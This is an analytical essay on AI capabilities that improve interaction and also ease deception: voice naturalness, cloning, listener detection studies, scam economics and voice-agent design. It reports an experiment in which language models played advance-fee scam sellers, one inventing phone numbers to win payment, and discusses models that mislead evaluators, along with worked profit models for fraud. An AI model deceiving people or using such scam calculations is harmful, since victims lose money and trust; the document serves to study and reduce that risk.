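# AI capabilities that improve both interaction and deception

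## The question and the terms it needs

AI systems now produce speech, prose, documents, pictures and video that people find easy to use and often cannot tell from human work. Developers pursue these qualities because a natural voice is easier to talk to and a clean document is easier to read. Someone who wants to pass off a machine as a person, or a forgery as a genuine record, wants the same qualities. This overlap could be inherent in the technology, or it could only reflect how companies have built it so far. The answer matters a good deal to anyone trying to design safer systems.

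In October 2026 Block, the payments company behind Square and Cash App, showed a research preview of Dessa, a speech model that listens and talks at the same time and laughs, pauses and interrupts much as people do. Croucher argued in *The robotic voice was a safety feature. Now it's gone* (2026) that the mechanical sound of older synthetic speech had protected people, because anyone who heard it knew at once that it was a machine. Croucher grants that the developers had good reasons to remove it. An elderly person phoning a health line may find a natural voice easier to deal with. But the warmth that reassures this caller would also make her less suspicious if a criminal were using the voice.

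The developers see a different danger from the one Croucher describes. In Block's *Dessa*, the page that introduces the model, they complain that current voice AI barely detects emotion, and ask the reader to imagine being in serious pain while the machine carries on. They call this the safety problem. The two views are compatible, since Block's example is about what the machine hears and Croucher's is about what the caller hears. A system could in principle notice pain in a voice and still answer in a tone that nobody would mistake for a person's.

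So there are two questions. Do the honest benefit and the deceptive one come from a single capability, or from several that tend to arrive together? And can a designer keep the benefit while cutting the harm? An answer to one does not settle the other. A single capability may still be manageable if someone can control who uses it, and distinct capabilities may be hard to pull apart in practice if one training method produces them all at once. (Dessa, which learned only from recordings of human conversation, may be a case of this.)

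Listeners could tell from the robotic voice that no person was speaking, but not whether the message was true. The voice was also no help against human fraudsters. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) makes a more careful claim, that if listeners can reliably distinguish an AI voice, its potential to deceive is substantially reduced. This depends mostly on how reliably listeners can tell the difference, which experimenters can measure.

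### Interaction quality and deception

Interaction quality is how easy, natural and satisfying a system is to use, as shown by its users' judgments or their results. The definition includes both because they can differ. For example, people may enjoy a tutor that teaches them little.

Naturalness is only one part of good interaction, and more of it does not always help. In 2026 Google began rolling out a new voice for spoken directions in Google Maps, meant to sound more natural with help from its Gemini models. People hated it, according to *Google Maps changed its default voice to be more ‘natural.’* (Stechyson, 2026). Perhaps drivers want to hear about the next turn and nothing else. The evidence is a news story about complaints rather than a survey of drivers, but it is reason enough not to assume that a voice works well because it sounds human.

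A quality rating also doesn't measure whether the listener recognized the speech as synthetic. In *I Hear, Therefore I Trust* (Erscoi and Kinnunen, 2026), 47 participants marked the stretches of speech they suspected were synthetic and rated the clips for qualities such as expressiveness, clarity and how mechanical they sounded. They detected fully synthetic speech at below-chance levels, even though they rated real and synthetic clips differently. The sample is small, but the result suggests that quality scores are an unreliable way to estimate deception.

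Deception is harder to define. Traditionally, to deceive is to intentionally cause a false belief, knowing or believing it to be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) explains why many philosophers find the dictionary definition, causing someone to believe what is false, too broad. For example, Steffi tells Paul about a talk on "Lewis and the Christians", meaning the philosopher David Lewis, and Paul thinks she means C. S. Lewis. She has caused a false belief without trying to trick anyone. Some philosophers don't require intent, and Chisholm and Feehan's 1977 definition allows for deceiving by accident. Those who do require it use "mislead" for causing false beliefs, whether on purpose or not.

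Leaving intent aside, the philosophical account of deceiving is much wider than that of lying, in ways that make it easier to apply to machines. Lying requires a statement, but a person can deceive without making one, for example by packing a bag as though leaving on holiday in order to catch a thief, or by wearing a police uniform without being an officer. A person can even deceive by telling the truth in a faked accent. A synthetic voice that reads out the correct opening hours, and leaves the caller thinking that a receptionist is reading them, works in much the same way. "Deceive" is also a success verb. A lie that nobody believes is still a lie, but deception occurs only when somebody holds the false belief, and an experimenter can count false beliefs.

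From here on, deception means causing someone to hold a false belief, whether or not anyone intended it. Stricter philosophers would call this "misleading". The broad definition suits the evidence because a listener's mistake looks the same in the data whatever the speaker's motives were, and because AI systems cause some false beliefs that nobody intended. The drawback is that calling something deception no longer implies blame, which requires separate proof of intent.

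*AI Deception* (Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on models that mislead people, also does not require intent, but it adds a different condition. It defines a signal as deceptive when the receiver forms a belief that conflicts with the signaler's own and acts reasonably on it, in a way that benefits or could benefit the signaler. This definition fits a model that fools its evaluators, but it fits telephone fraud badly, because the criminal collects the money and the voice model gains nothing. The wide definition therefore has no benefit condition.

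### Four things to be wrong about

AI output can leave a person with a false belief about any of the following:

- A fact. An email in perfect English says that the recipient's bank account is frozen, and it is not.
- A person's identity. In 2025 an impostor contacted three foreign ministers using an AI imitation of the voice of Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, as Croucher recounts.
- Whether a human is present. Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, placed undisclosed AI agents in text-based group tasks. Asked afterwards, participants judged these teammates human 358 times and AI 217 times, and were unsure 110 times.
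- How reliable an answer is. A model with no access to the literature produces a plausible citation to a paper that does not exist, and the reader takes the answer to be well researched. Chen and colleagues class a fabrication of this kind as an error, because it serves no strategy. On the wide definition the reader's misplaced trust is enough.

A single message can cause more than one of these. Two days before the 2024 New Hampshire primary, voters received calls in which an AI imitation of President Biden told them not to vote. Anyone fooled by the calls was wrong about both who was speaking and what Biden wanted them to do.

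The distinction shows up in measurements too. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) tested separately whether listeners could identify a speaker and whether they could detect an AI-generated voice. In the identity test, 304 listeners heard pairs of clips and judged whether both had the same speaker. They matched a real speaker with that speaker's clone about 80% of the time, though they rarely confused two real people with similar voices. Another 300 listeners classified single clips as real or AI-generated, and were right about 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices. Listeners were apparently easier to fool about a speaker's identity than about whether a voice was AI-generated. Part of the gap may come from the instructions, since nobody told the identity group that some voices might be artificial.

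A measure that prevents one kind of false belief may not prevent others. For example, a caller that discloses it is an AI can still deceive the listener by falsely saying that their bank account is frozen.

### Dual use and separability

A dual-use capability serves both legitimate and harmful ends. Synthetic speech is an example. Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, list screen readers for people with impaired sight and speech devices for people who have lost their voices, then note that the same technology can be misused. They also mention Daisy, a voice agent that the telecommunications company O2 released to waste phone scammers' time by keeping them talking. Daisy deceives its callers, but most people would probably call that a legitimate use. Deceptive uses are therefore not always harmful, even if the two overlap heavily.

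Whether the harm from a dual-use capability can be reduced without losing much of the benefit depends on whether the two effects are separable. Two effects are separable when a design choice can reduce one by much more than the other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an audible tone at the start of each call cuts the share of callers who think they have reached a person from 60% to 10%, while the share who are satisfied falls from 80% to 77%. In that case the tone has separated the effects. If satisfaction had dropped to 30%, the tone would mostly have made the product worse. Separability is therefore a matter of degree and depends on the particular design choice, and establishing it requires measuring both effects.

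A designer can try to remove a component, mark the output, or restrict who may use the system. Removing a component means taking out the part that enables deception and leaving the part that helps, as with an assistant that follows emotion and answers promptly but sounds like a machine. This works only if people place little value on what the designer removes. Marking leaves the output as it was and adds information about its origin, such as a spoken announcement or a hidden signal that software can detect. It works only if the information reaches the person at risk and a deceiver cannot strip it out or switch to a tool that never adds it.

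Restriction limits who can use a capability without changing the capability itself, so it could work even if honest and deceptive uses relied on exactly the same capability. For example, a company might clone a voice only for customers who prove that the voice is theirs. The weakness of restriction is that people who are refused may find a comparable tool elsewhere.

Chen and colleagues argue in their survey that deception and advanced reasoning are so entangled that nobody can remove the deception without damaging the model's core intelligence. But their argument concerns models that mislead for their own advantage, so it does not readily extend to a criminal using a cloned voice. It also does not address marks or access rules. The survey recommends changing training objectives and limiting the tools that models can reach, so even Chen and colleagues assume that reducing deception has acceptable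 tradeoffs.

### How well people can tell

Much of the evidence comes from experiments in which people sort real items from fakes. The usual measure of their skill is sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"). It comes from signal detection theory, which applies wherever people must tell two types of stimuli apart (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999, *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*).

Suppose each voice clip gives a listener some impression of how human it sounds. The impressions from real clips form a bell curve, and those from fakes form another of the same width, shifted towards "machine". The listener picks a cutoff and calls everything above it human. Sensitivity is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. Moving the cutoff changes the listener's bias but not their sensitivity.

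To calculate it, let H be the share of real items that people call human and F the share of fakes that they call human. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where z turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.6) is about 0.25. Take a test with equal numbers of real and fake items and a listener with no bias. An accuracy of 60% means that H is 0.6 and F is 0.4, which gives 0.25 − (−0.25), or a d′ of about 0.5. An accuracy of 50% gives 0. For scale, 75% gives about 1.35 and 90% about 2.6.

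Accuracy on its own is a poorer guide. It mixes the ability to tell things apart with the willingness to say "human", as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science explains. With equal numbers of each kind, the proportion correct is 0.5 + (H − F)/2, a formula found in teaching notes from the University of Birmingham. Only the gap between H and F counts, so listeners with very different habits can get the same score:

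| Imaginary listener | Real voices called human | Fakes called human | Accuracy | d′ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No bias | 60% | 40% | 60% | 0.51 |
| Trusting | 90% | 70% | 60% | 0.76 |
| Calls nearly everything human | 99% | 99% | 50% | 0 |

The trusting listener is as accurate as the unbiased one and slightly more sensitive to the difference between real and fake clips, yet accepts seven fakes in ten. Accuracy is even more misleading when the numbers of real and fake clips are unequal. If nine clips in ten were real, a listener who called nearly everything human would score about 89% even with no ability to tell real from fake.

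Real listeners often lean towards answering "human", as two groups of 50 people did when Lavan and colleagues played them 40 human voices and 40 AI voices. One group heard generic AI voices, modelled on nobody in particular. They called 81% of the human voices and 41% of the AI voices human, and their average d′ was 1.30. The other group heard AI clones of the human speakers. Their figures were 62% and 58%, and their average d′ was 0.10, too close to zero to count as any ability to tell the voices apart. Both groups heard the same human recordings, so the drop from 81% to 62% came from the AI voices played alongside them.

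People can also be biased towards suspicion. Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, repeated a 2021 online listening game with newer speech systems. Accuracy on fakes barely changed, from 72.9% to 71.2%, while accuracy on real recordings fell from 72.7% to 64.1%. They conclude that people have grown more distrustful, not worse at hearing the flaws in synthetic speech. But sensitivity, calculated from their figures, fell from about 1.21 to 0.92. If listeners had only become more suspicious, they would have caught roughly 80% of the fakes instead of 71%. The newer game used 138 speech systems, compared with 13 in the older one, so the most likely explanation is that the fakes improved and listeners also became more suspicious. The extra suspicion offset most of the drop in fakes caught, but led listeners to misjudge more real recordings.

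## Why better output makes deception cheaper

Listening tests measure how often people mistake a fake for the real thing. A fraudster also cares how many of the people who are fooled then hand over money, and how much it costs to talk to them all.

Better AI output can help a deceiver in three ways. It can remove spelling mistakes, a robotic tone and other cues that would have exposed a fake. It can persuade more of the people who take it as genuine. And it can replace paid human labour by keeping up a conversation that a person would otherwise have to hold. One model may do all three, but each effect can occur without the others.

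In romance-baiting, a fraudster befriends or courts a stranger by text for weeks, then steers them into a fake cryptocurrency investment. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 145 insiders from these operations, many of them trafficked workers held in compounds in Southeast Asia. All 34 interviewed from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT every day, mostly to polish tone, translate and draft replies. This hid signs that the writer was foreign, but a person still handled the chat. In the paper's week-long trial, volunteers trusted an AI partner more than a human one, yet insiders said trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying for access to a model. So persuasion had improved without saving any labour, whereas recorded sales calls had replaced the caller decades earlier but persuaded hardly anyone.

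Polished writing can even be a sign that the writer is an AI. Gressel and colleagues had their software split up its messages, add small typos and pause as if typing, because a chatbot's usual long, flawless, instant replies would have revealed that the partner was an AI.

### Signals that a liar can afford

Many of the cues people rely on are what economists call costly signals, an idea that goes back to Michael Spence's 1973 work on the job market. An employer cannot see how able an applicant is, but can learn something from a qualification if able people find it easier to earn. More generally, a signal is informative only as long as honest people find it easier to send than dishonest people do.

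Let B be what a sender gains from being believed, h the cost of the signal to an honest sender and d its cost to a dishonest one. Honest senders use the signal and dishonest ones stay away when

h < B < d

Suppose a sender gains $100 if the recipient believes it is a real supplier. A detailed business proposal costs a real supplier $10, because it already has the facts, but costs an impostor $300 in research, so only real suppliers will send one. If AI cuts the impostor's cost to $5, both will send one, which game theorists call pooling, and the recipient can no longer use the proposal to tell them apart.

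A proposal can still be informative when some impostors are able to produce one. Suppose half of the would-be senders are honest and all of the honest ones send a proposal, while only one impostor in ten is able to. A proposal is then genuine with probability 0.5/(0.5 + 0.05), or about 91%. Once every impostor can send one, the probability falls to 50%, the same as before the recipient read anything. The proposal stops being informative because it has become easy for impostors to produce, regardless of how easy it is for honest people.

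Honest senders can respond by producing more. Suppose each page of a proposal costs a strong applicant $5 and a weak one $10, and being taken for a strong applicant is worth $100. Ten pages are enough to deter the weak applicant, and they cost the strong one $50. If AI cuts the cost of a page to $0.80 for the strong applicant and $1 for the weak one, it takes 100 pages to deter the weak applicant. The strong applicant then pays $80 to prove their ability, which is more than before even though each page is much cheaper.

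*The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026) models a fuller version of this problem, in which AI reduces the advantage stronger senders have over weaker ones in producing signals. Senders may respond by signalling so much more that the extra effort exceeds what AI saves. Alternatively, both kinds of sender may send the same signal, or the stronger ones may turn to evidence that AI helps with less, such as a supervised work trial. Signals can still be informative in the model, and they are fully informative when several providers compete to sell the same existing tool. The model is theoretical and concerns ability rather than fraud, but it gives reason to doubt that easily produced text must make all communication worthless. However, *Making Talk Cheap* (2025) concludes that written proposals alone give employers no information in equilibrium once workers can customize them for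 free.

Some signals that people ask for have always been easy to fake. In *I Do Intend to Deliver* (Squire, 2026), ten current language models each played a Facebook Marketplace seller who gives away patio furniture but wants a delivery fee in advance, which is a common scam. The same model also played the buyer, with one of four personalities. The most guarded buyer wanted some sign that the seller could be found again, such as a full name or a phone number. Moonshot's Kimi K3 invented a phone number in 16 of its 30 conversations with this buyer, and the buyer paid in all 16. A liar can type a phone number as easily as an honest seller can. The number is much better evidence if someone answers when the buyer calls it, but the experiment allowed no calls.

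When only a human could supply it, long personal attention was some evidence of a seller's good faith. Half an hour of answering questions is about as much work for a fraudster as for an honest seller, but the honest seller may close a sale after every third conversation and the fraudster only after every hundredth. The fraudster then spends 50 hours per success, compared with an hour and a half for the honest seller.

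### Why scammers tell absurd stories

Cormac Herley argued in *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They are From Nigeria?* (2012) that email scammers benefit from the absurdity of their story about a stranger in Nigeria who needs help moving a fortune abroad. The attention that fraud requires also explains why they keep using the story even though most people have heard it.

Sending an email costs almost nothing, but replying to the people who answer takes work, and the scammer earns nothing from those who back out before paying. Herley, a Microsoft researcher, treats these people as false positives, like healthy patients whom a medical test flags as ill. A ridiculous story puts off nearly everyone except the most gullible, so the few who reply are unusually likely to pay. This matters most when potential victims are rare. In Herley's analysis, if their density falls tenfold, the number an attacker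 finds can fall a thousandfold, because so few remain worth pursuing.

A simplified version of the argument fits in one line. Let r be the share of recipients who reply, q the share of repliers who pay, G the gain from each payer and c the cost of a conversation. Then

profit per message = r(qG − c)

The figures below are illustrative, not estimates. In this example, G is $2,000. A plausible message draws replies from 2% of recipients, and 1% of those who reply pay. An absurd message draws replies from 0.1% of recipients, and 10% of those who reply pay.

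| Story | Cost of a conversation | Conversations per million messages | Payers per million messages | Profit per message |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plausible | $40 | 20,000 | 200 | −$0.40 |
| Absurd | $40 | 1,000 | 100 | $0.16 |
| Plausible | $1 | 20,000 | 200 | $0.38 |
| Absurd | $1 | 1,000 | 100 | $0.20 |

At $40 a conversation, the plausible story gets twice as many people to pay as the absurd one but still loses money, because the scammer also has to talk to 19,800 people who never pay. At $1, the plausible story earns almost twice as much as the absurd one. The two are equally profitable at about $10.50. A scammer who keeps the absurd story gains only about four cents per message from cheaper conversations, so most of the benefit comes from switching to the plausible one. Switching also expands the pool of targets from 1,000 people to 20,000, including many who would have dismissed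 the story about a Nigerian fortune.

Of the three channels, removing cues mainly raises r, persuasion raises q, and replacing labour lowers c. When a conversation costs $40, doubling the replies to the plausible message doubles the loss to $0.80 per message, and doubling the share who pay only gets the scammer to break-even. So a more convincing message can increase the scammer's losses while humans have to answer the replies, but it becomes valuable once they don't. If both the replies and the share who pay double, and a conversation costs $1, profit is $1.56 per message.

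Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* objects that Herley's explanation of the Nigerian emails lacks data on which emails succeed. Scammers may copy friends and relatives who did well, or prefer a country where they can supply local documents and accomplices. Many of the Nigerian stories online may even come from beginners who earn little. These are fair objections to Herley's account of why scammers mention Nigeria, but his economic argument doesn't depend on that account. There is also separate evidence that scammers ration their labour. Gressel and colleagues found that workers in scam compounds ask about a target's job, finances and family in the first few conversations, and drop people who seem poor, sceptical or slow to reply.

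Cheap conversation also weakens the popular countermeasure of wasting scammers' time. Suppose that nine people or bots pretend to be victims for every real reply to the absurd message. At $40 a conversation, these decoys turn the scammer's profit of $0.16 per message into a loss of $0.20. At $1 a conversation, decoys reduce the profit by only about a cent per message. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (2026) accordingly values AI decoys for the intelligence they extract from scammers, and predicts that scammers will respond by automating the screening of decoys.

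### What a conversation costs now

Squire's experiment gives the most direct recent estimate of the cost per victim. Each of the ten models held 120 conversations as the seller, and 737 of the 1,200 ended with the buyer paying in advance. The 1,200 conversations cost $18.12 in total, or about 2.5 cents per payment. A real scammer would pay only for the seller's side, which came to less than half a cent per payment on four of the models and about 13 cents on Claude Opus 5.5, which usually agreed to be paid on delivery.

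The buyers were also models, instructed to want the furniture, so the 61% payment rate is weak evidence of how often people would pay. The cost figure is more robust. Each conversation costs half a cent and the fee is $35, so a scammer covers the cost of the conversations if one person in 7,000 pays. If real people took ten times as much model time, one in 700 would be enough.

This seems to contradict the insiders who told Gressel and colleagues that trafficked workers cost less than model access, but both could be right. The insiders spoke in 2024 and 2025 about relationships that last for weeks, while Squire's successful scams in late 2026 typically ended on the third turn. Forced labour is also very cheap, so a fraudster who has to pay ordinary wages would save far more by using a model.

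### When talk is not the bottleneck

Cheaper or better conversation only helps where conversation was holding the scammer back. The simple formula leaves out the cost of reaching people and the difficulty of keeping the money. Let m be the cost of delivering each message, including replacement accounts, and t the share of takings lost to frozen payments and launderers' fees:

profit per message = r(q(1 − t)G − c) − m

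If t is 50% and m is 20 cents, the plausible message loses two cents even when a conversation costs $1, and the absurd one loses ten. If the conversation were free, the plausible message would only break even.

Such costs can easily exceed the price of the text. In the compounds, an identity for a social media or dating profile often cost $70 to $100. If a platform closed a $70 profile after 100 conversations, the profile alone would have cost 70 cents per conversation, at least 140 times the cost per conversation of Squire's cheapest sellers. Squire's test did not include accounts, listings or moving money.

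Staffing imposes a similar limit. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, Gressel and colleagues found that 87% worked on first contact and building trust, mostly through scripted text. The other 13% took victims' money in the final stage or worked in management, laundering and technical roles. Automating all the scripted chat could eliminate most of the payroll, but the operation could not rob more people unless the remaining 13% could handle more victims. Insiders considered the final stage too important to leave to a machine.

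Criminals' discussions also suggest that AI has changed some parts of fraud much more than others. In *All the Pieces Matter!*, Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026) studied 67,976 posts and 305,048 comments in nine fraud communities on Dread, a darknet forum, and sorted the communities into six stages, from acquiring technical tools to laundering the proceeds. Generative AI had spread widely through the communities that build and share knowledge, such as those on hacking and stolen card data, but had barely touched the operational stages, in which criminals forge identities, attack banks and launder money. Forum talk is an imperfect guide to practice, though, since people discuss some things more freely than others.

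Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, reached a similar conclusion from a collection of more than 100 million forum and chat posts. They found little disruption overall. The clearest effects were in work that criminals had already largely automated, such as running social media bots, and in approach emails and some romance scams. They identified administration, cashing out and customer management as a key barrier to growth. Customer management partly involves conversation, so AI could eventually lower that barrier. The study covers the online underground rather than organized crime groups, and models have improved since it appeared in March 2026.

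Automation could raise or lower a syndicate's risk from police. More victims mean more complaints, which could bring more investigations. But software can also replace captive workers, whose compounds police can raid. Gressel and colleagues list avoiding raids among the reasons a syndicate would automate, so replacing workers could benefit a syndicate even where it saves no wages.

### Counting only the added harm

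A fraud that uses AI may have been possible without it. Marginal risk is the harm that a technology adds beyond what was already possible. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) presents a framework for assessing the marginal risk of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Its six steps are to identify the threat, establish the existing risk, establish the existing defences, look for evidence of added risk, consider how easily defenders could respond, and state the uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six of the studies incomplete.

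Existing defences are easy to forget when judging how much harm better output adds. Phishing messages trick people into giving up passwords or money, but Kapoor and colleagues note that email filters can catch them whether a person or a model wrote them. If the filter deletes the message, better prose adds no harm. They judge the added risk from sexualized fake images of real people to be considerable, however, because adapted models let non-experts make images that once took skill with Photoshop.

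The harm AI adds also depends on what the scammer would have done without it. In the worked example, a scammer who pays $40 per conversation does best with the absurd story and finds 100 victims per million messages. With AI at $1 per conversation, the same scammer switches to the plausible story and finds 200, so AI adds 100 victims. A scammer whose workers cost only $5 per conversation would already be using the plausible story, so AI would add no victims per message. Profit would still rise from 30 to 38 cents per message, which may attract more scammers or pay for more messages. Compounds that rely on forced labour may be close to this second case.

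*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) estimates the risk AI adds by comparing nine kinds of cyberattack with and without it. It breaks risk down into the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the chance of success and the damage per success. Since these multiply, a 50% rise in each would increase expected harm about fivefold. The models showed added risk in seven of the nine scenarios, and all four factors contributed, so AI was increasing both the quantity and the quality of attacks. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They had no suitable test of social engineering, the manipulation of people, so they inferred the effect of AI from tests of hacking skill. The estimates are therefore weakest for the harm that better conversation would cause.

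## Natural voices and copied voices

A phone call is harder to automate than a text chat. A voice system has to respond within about a second, handle interruptions and sound like a person, and until recently these systems were bad at all three. Companies have been fixing these faults because they annoy customers, but the fixes also remove several of the cues people use to recognize a machine.

### Three ways to build a talking machine

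The oldest design, called a cascade, is a chain of three programs. The first transcribes what the caller says, then a language model writes a reply, and a third program reads it aloud. The original ChatGPT Voice worked this way, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026). Each program adds delay, so replies come slowly. The transcript also keeps only the words, so if one caller sobs "I'm fine" and another says it cheerfully, the language model receives the same text. For this reason, *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen* (Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou, 2026) left cascades out of its test of how voice systems respond to emotion.

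Turn-based audio models, such as ChatGPT's later Advanced Voice Mode, take in and produce sound within a single model. This removes the handovers and lets the caller's tone affect the reply. But the model still has to wait for the caller to finish, which it usually detects from silence. A longer wait makes it less likely to interrupt people who have only stopped to think, but delays every reply.

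Bastani and Modarressi (2026), in *People Making Conversation*, measured this trade-off. They played voice systems moments from recorded casual conversations when one person paused and the other kept quiet, and tested whether the systems would keep quiet too. OpenAI's GPT Realtime spoke during the pause 26% of the time when it waited for 300 milliseconds of silence, and 17% when it waited for 500. A setting that also judges from the words whether the speaker has finished cut this to 6%, but the system's first words then typically came six seconds after the speaker had resumed. Systems from OpenAI, Google and xAI that relied on silence replied to almost every pause, but most of their replies came after the person had started talking again.

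Full-duplex models can listen and speak at the same time. GPT-Live, which OpenAI released in July 2026, can choose many times a second whether to speak, keep listening, pause, interrupt or call another tool. This lets it produce backchannels, such as "mhmm" and "yeah", which listeners use to show that they are following without taking over the conversation. A turn-based model can't do this because the moment has passed by the time it can speak. The same delay affects laughter. According to Block, Dessa laughs mid-sentence as soon as something is funny, whereas other models wait for the speaker to finish.

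Dessa was trained only on recorded conversation, so anything it learned about sighs, sarcasm or accents came directly from sound. Its training required hundreds of times fewer words than a language model's. In one of Block's recordings, it gasps "oh my god" under its breath at a surprise and then answers in what sounds like a tearful voice. Block chose these recordings, so they show what Dessa can do at its best but not how often it performs that well.

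Being able to speak at any moment does not guarantee good timing. Bastani and Modarressi also tested two earlier full-duplex models, Moshi and PersonaPlex. Moshi stayed silent at 39% of the pauses and PersonaPlex at 22%, much more often than the turn-based systems. But when they cut in, they typically did so within 0.4 seconds, and at the end of a turn they tended to talk for far longer than the human had. The benchmark compares a system's timing with a person's and does not use listener ratings. It did not include GPT-Live or Dessa, so its results are better evidence about full-duplex models as a type than about the best current ones.

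Instant conversation also limits how long an AI system can think. A text model can take as long as it needs, but a voice agent that does the same leaves the caller waiting in silence. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems on 278 customer-service tasks, such as exchanging goods or changing a flight. GPT-5, working in text with time to reason, completed 85% of them. Voice agents from Google, OpenAI and xAI completed between 31% and 51% with clean audio, and between 26% and 38% with background noise, varied accents and interruptions.

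GPT-Live avoids this by using two models. One talks with the user, and when a question needs a search or careful reasoning, it passes the question to the second, initially GPT-5.5, and continues the conversation until the answer comes back. OpenAI reports that GPT-Live beats Advanced Voice Mode on OpenAI's own variant of a later telecom test in the τ-Voice series, so the March 2026 scores are probably out of date.

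The split between the talking model and the background model also matters for deception. A long silence after a hard question used to be a cue that the caller was talking to a machine, but the talking model can now fill it with small talk. OpenAI also plans to use each new frontier model as the background model, so any improvement in how well text models reason or persuade can carry over to phone calls without anyone rebuilding the voice.

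### What people gain from talking to machines

In OpenAI's own tests, people strongly preferred both versions of GPT-Live to Advanced Voice Mode. The tests compared matched conversations of five to ten minutes, and participants answered questions about turn-taking, interruptions, flow and naturalness as well as overall preference. This is decent evidence that people like full-duplex conversation, but OpenAI was comparing its new product with its old one, and the tests measured what people enjoyed, not what they got done.

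The best evidence on results comes from hiring. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, ran an experiment with a recruitment company that fills entry-level customer-service jobs in the Philippines. They randomly assigned 67,056 applications to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent called Anna, or a choice between the two. Anna disclosed at the start of each call that it was an AI. Human recruiters reviewed every interview and made all hiring decisions.

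Of the applicants Anna interviewed, 9.73% received job offers, compared with 8.70% of those interviewed by a human. Anna's applicants were also 18% more likely to start a job and 17% more likely to complete a month in it. Only 15% of the company's recruiters had predicted a higher offer rate. In the survey, 3.30% of Anna's applicants reported gender discrimination, compared with 5.98% of those interviewed by a human.

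The recruiters knew which interviews Anna had conducted and gave those applicants higher scores, so some of the extra offers could reflect leniency. But if recruiters had just lowered their standards, the extra hires should have dropped out sooner. Instead, applicants who accepted an offer after an AI interview were 6% more likely to be employed a month later. In a revised version of *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) also found no decline in the productivity of the people hired.

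Anna did all this with the oldest of the three designs, a cascade. Applicants rated its interviews significantly less natural than human ones, 7% of the calls had technical problems, and 5% of applicants ended the interview because they did not want to talk to an AI. Even so, applicants interviewed by Anna were about as willing to recommend the company as those interviewed by a person. Jabarian and Henkel attribute the gains to consistency. Anna covered more of the required topics on average and varied less between interviews, while still responding to what each applicant said.

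The largest measured benefit of a voice agent came from Anna, which sounded less natural than a person and disclosed that it was a machine. For this kind of work, most of the value apparently doesn't depend on anyone mistaking the AI for a human. A more natural-sounding Anna might have done better, or had fewer applicants give up, but the experiment didn't test one.

When applicants had a choice, 78% chose the AI. This figure may be a little high, because anyone who did not choose in time received a call from Anna, which explained how it worked and asked them to decide. Applicants with lower test scores were more likely to choose the AI.

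Voice cloning has a different honest use. Someone who has lost their speech can type a sentence and have a device say it in a voice made from old recordings of their own. The voice is meant to sound like that particular person. *When voices can be cloned*, a paper mainly about singers, describes research in which people who speak through such devices judged AI voices by how they sounded, whether they recognized themselves in the voice, and whether it reflected their culture and language. The research shows what these users value, but it doesn't measure how much a cloned voice improves their lives.

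Cloning can also make a speaker easier to follow. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Acoustic and Perceptual Differences Between Standard and Accented Speech*, used three commercial systems to clone the voices of 20 speakers of standard Mandarin and 20 with heavy regional accents, then asked 67 native speakers to rate the results. Listeners found the clones easier to understand than the original recordings, and the gain was larger for the accented speakers. But they thought the accented speakers' clones sounded less like the person. Cloning had apparently removed part of the accent, which helps strangers follow the words but loses something friends would recognize.

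### How well listeners detect a machine

Many phone scams need only a voice that passes for human, because a caller who pretends to be from a bank or tax office does not have to sound like a specific person.

For *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) wrote four scam scripts about bank fraud, taxes, a lottery and a game-show prize. One human speaker and one synthetic voice from Play.ht each read every script twice, once calmly and once urgently, producing 16 clips of 10 to 15 seconds. The 22 listeners correctly identified the voice as human or AI 37.5% of the time. For six of the eight AI clips, more listeners thought the voice was human than AI.

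Bhatti and colleagues describe 37.5% as below chance, but they also report a d′ of about 0. With only two possible answers and no bias, 37.5% would mean a d′ of about −0.64, as though listeners could tell the voices apart but had the labels backwards. The two reported figures are compatible because listeners could also answer "uncertain", which counted as wrong. A listener who did so a quarter of the time and guessed otherwise would score 37.5% with a d′ of exactly 0. Judging from the results for individual clips, between 12% and 21% of the answers were "uncertain" and the other answers were right 42% to 47% of the time, so listeners were more or less guessing, or perhaps doing slightly worse.

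With only 22 listeners and two voices of each kind, the exact figures mean little, but the listeners' explanations are more useful. They treated "um", hesitations, stutters and audible breathing as signs of a person, and were suspicious of speech that was too smooth or too flat. But the scripts for both kinds of voice contained the same fillers and pauses, so these could not help anyone tell the two apart. Some human readings were monotonous, and listeners took them for machines. Listeners who had taken part in cybersecurity awareness programmes got 9.6 of the 16 clips wrong on average, compared with 10 for the whole group.

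Larger studies find that people do somewhat better than guessing. In a study by Barrington and colleagues, listeners sorting real voices from clones had a d′ of about 0.7, calculated from their average scores. They did better with longer clips and with unscripted speech. The clones were made with ElevenLabs' instant cloning service from two short recordings of each speaker, and the version tested is now well over a year old. In an experiment by Lavan and colleagues, where d′ for clones was close to zero, listeners thought some clones sounded more human than the people they copied.

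Brief training may do little to help people identify AI speech. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, training changed how listeners' brains responded to AI speech but did not make them better at identifying it.

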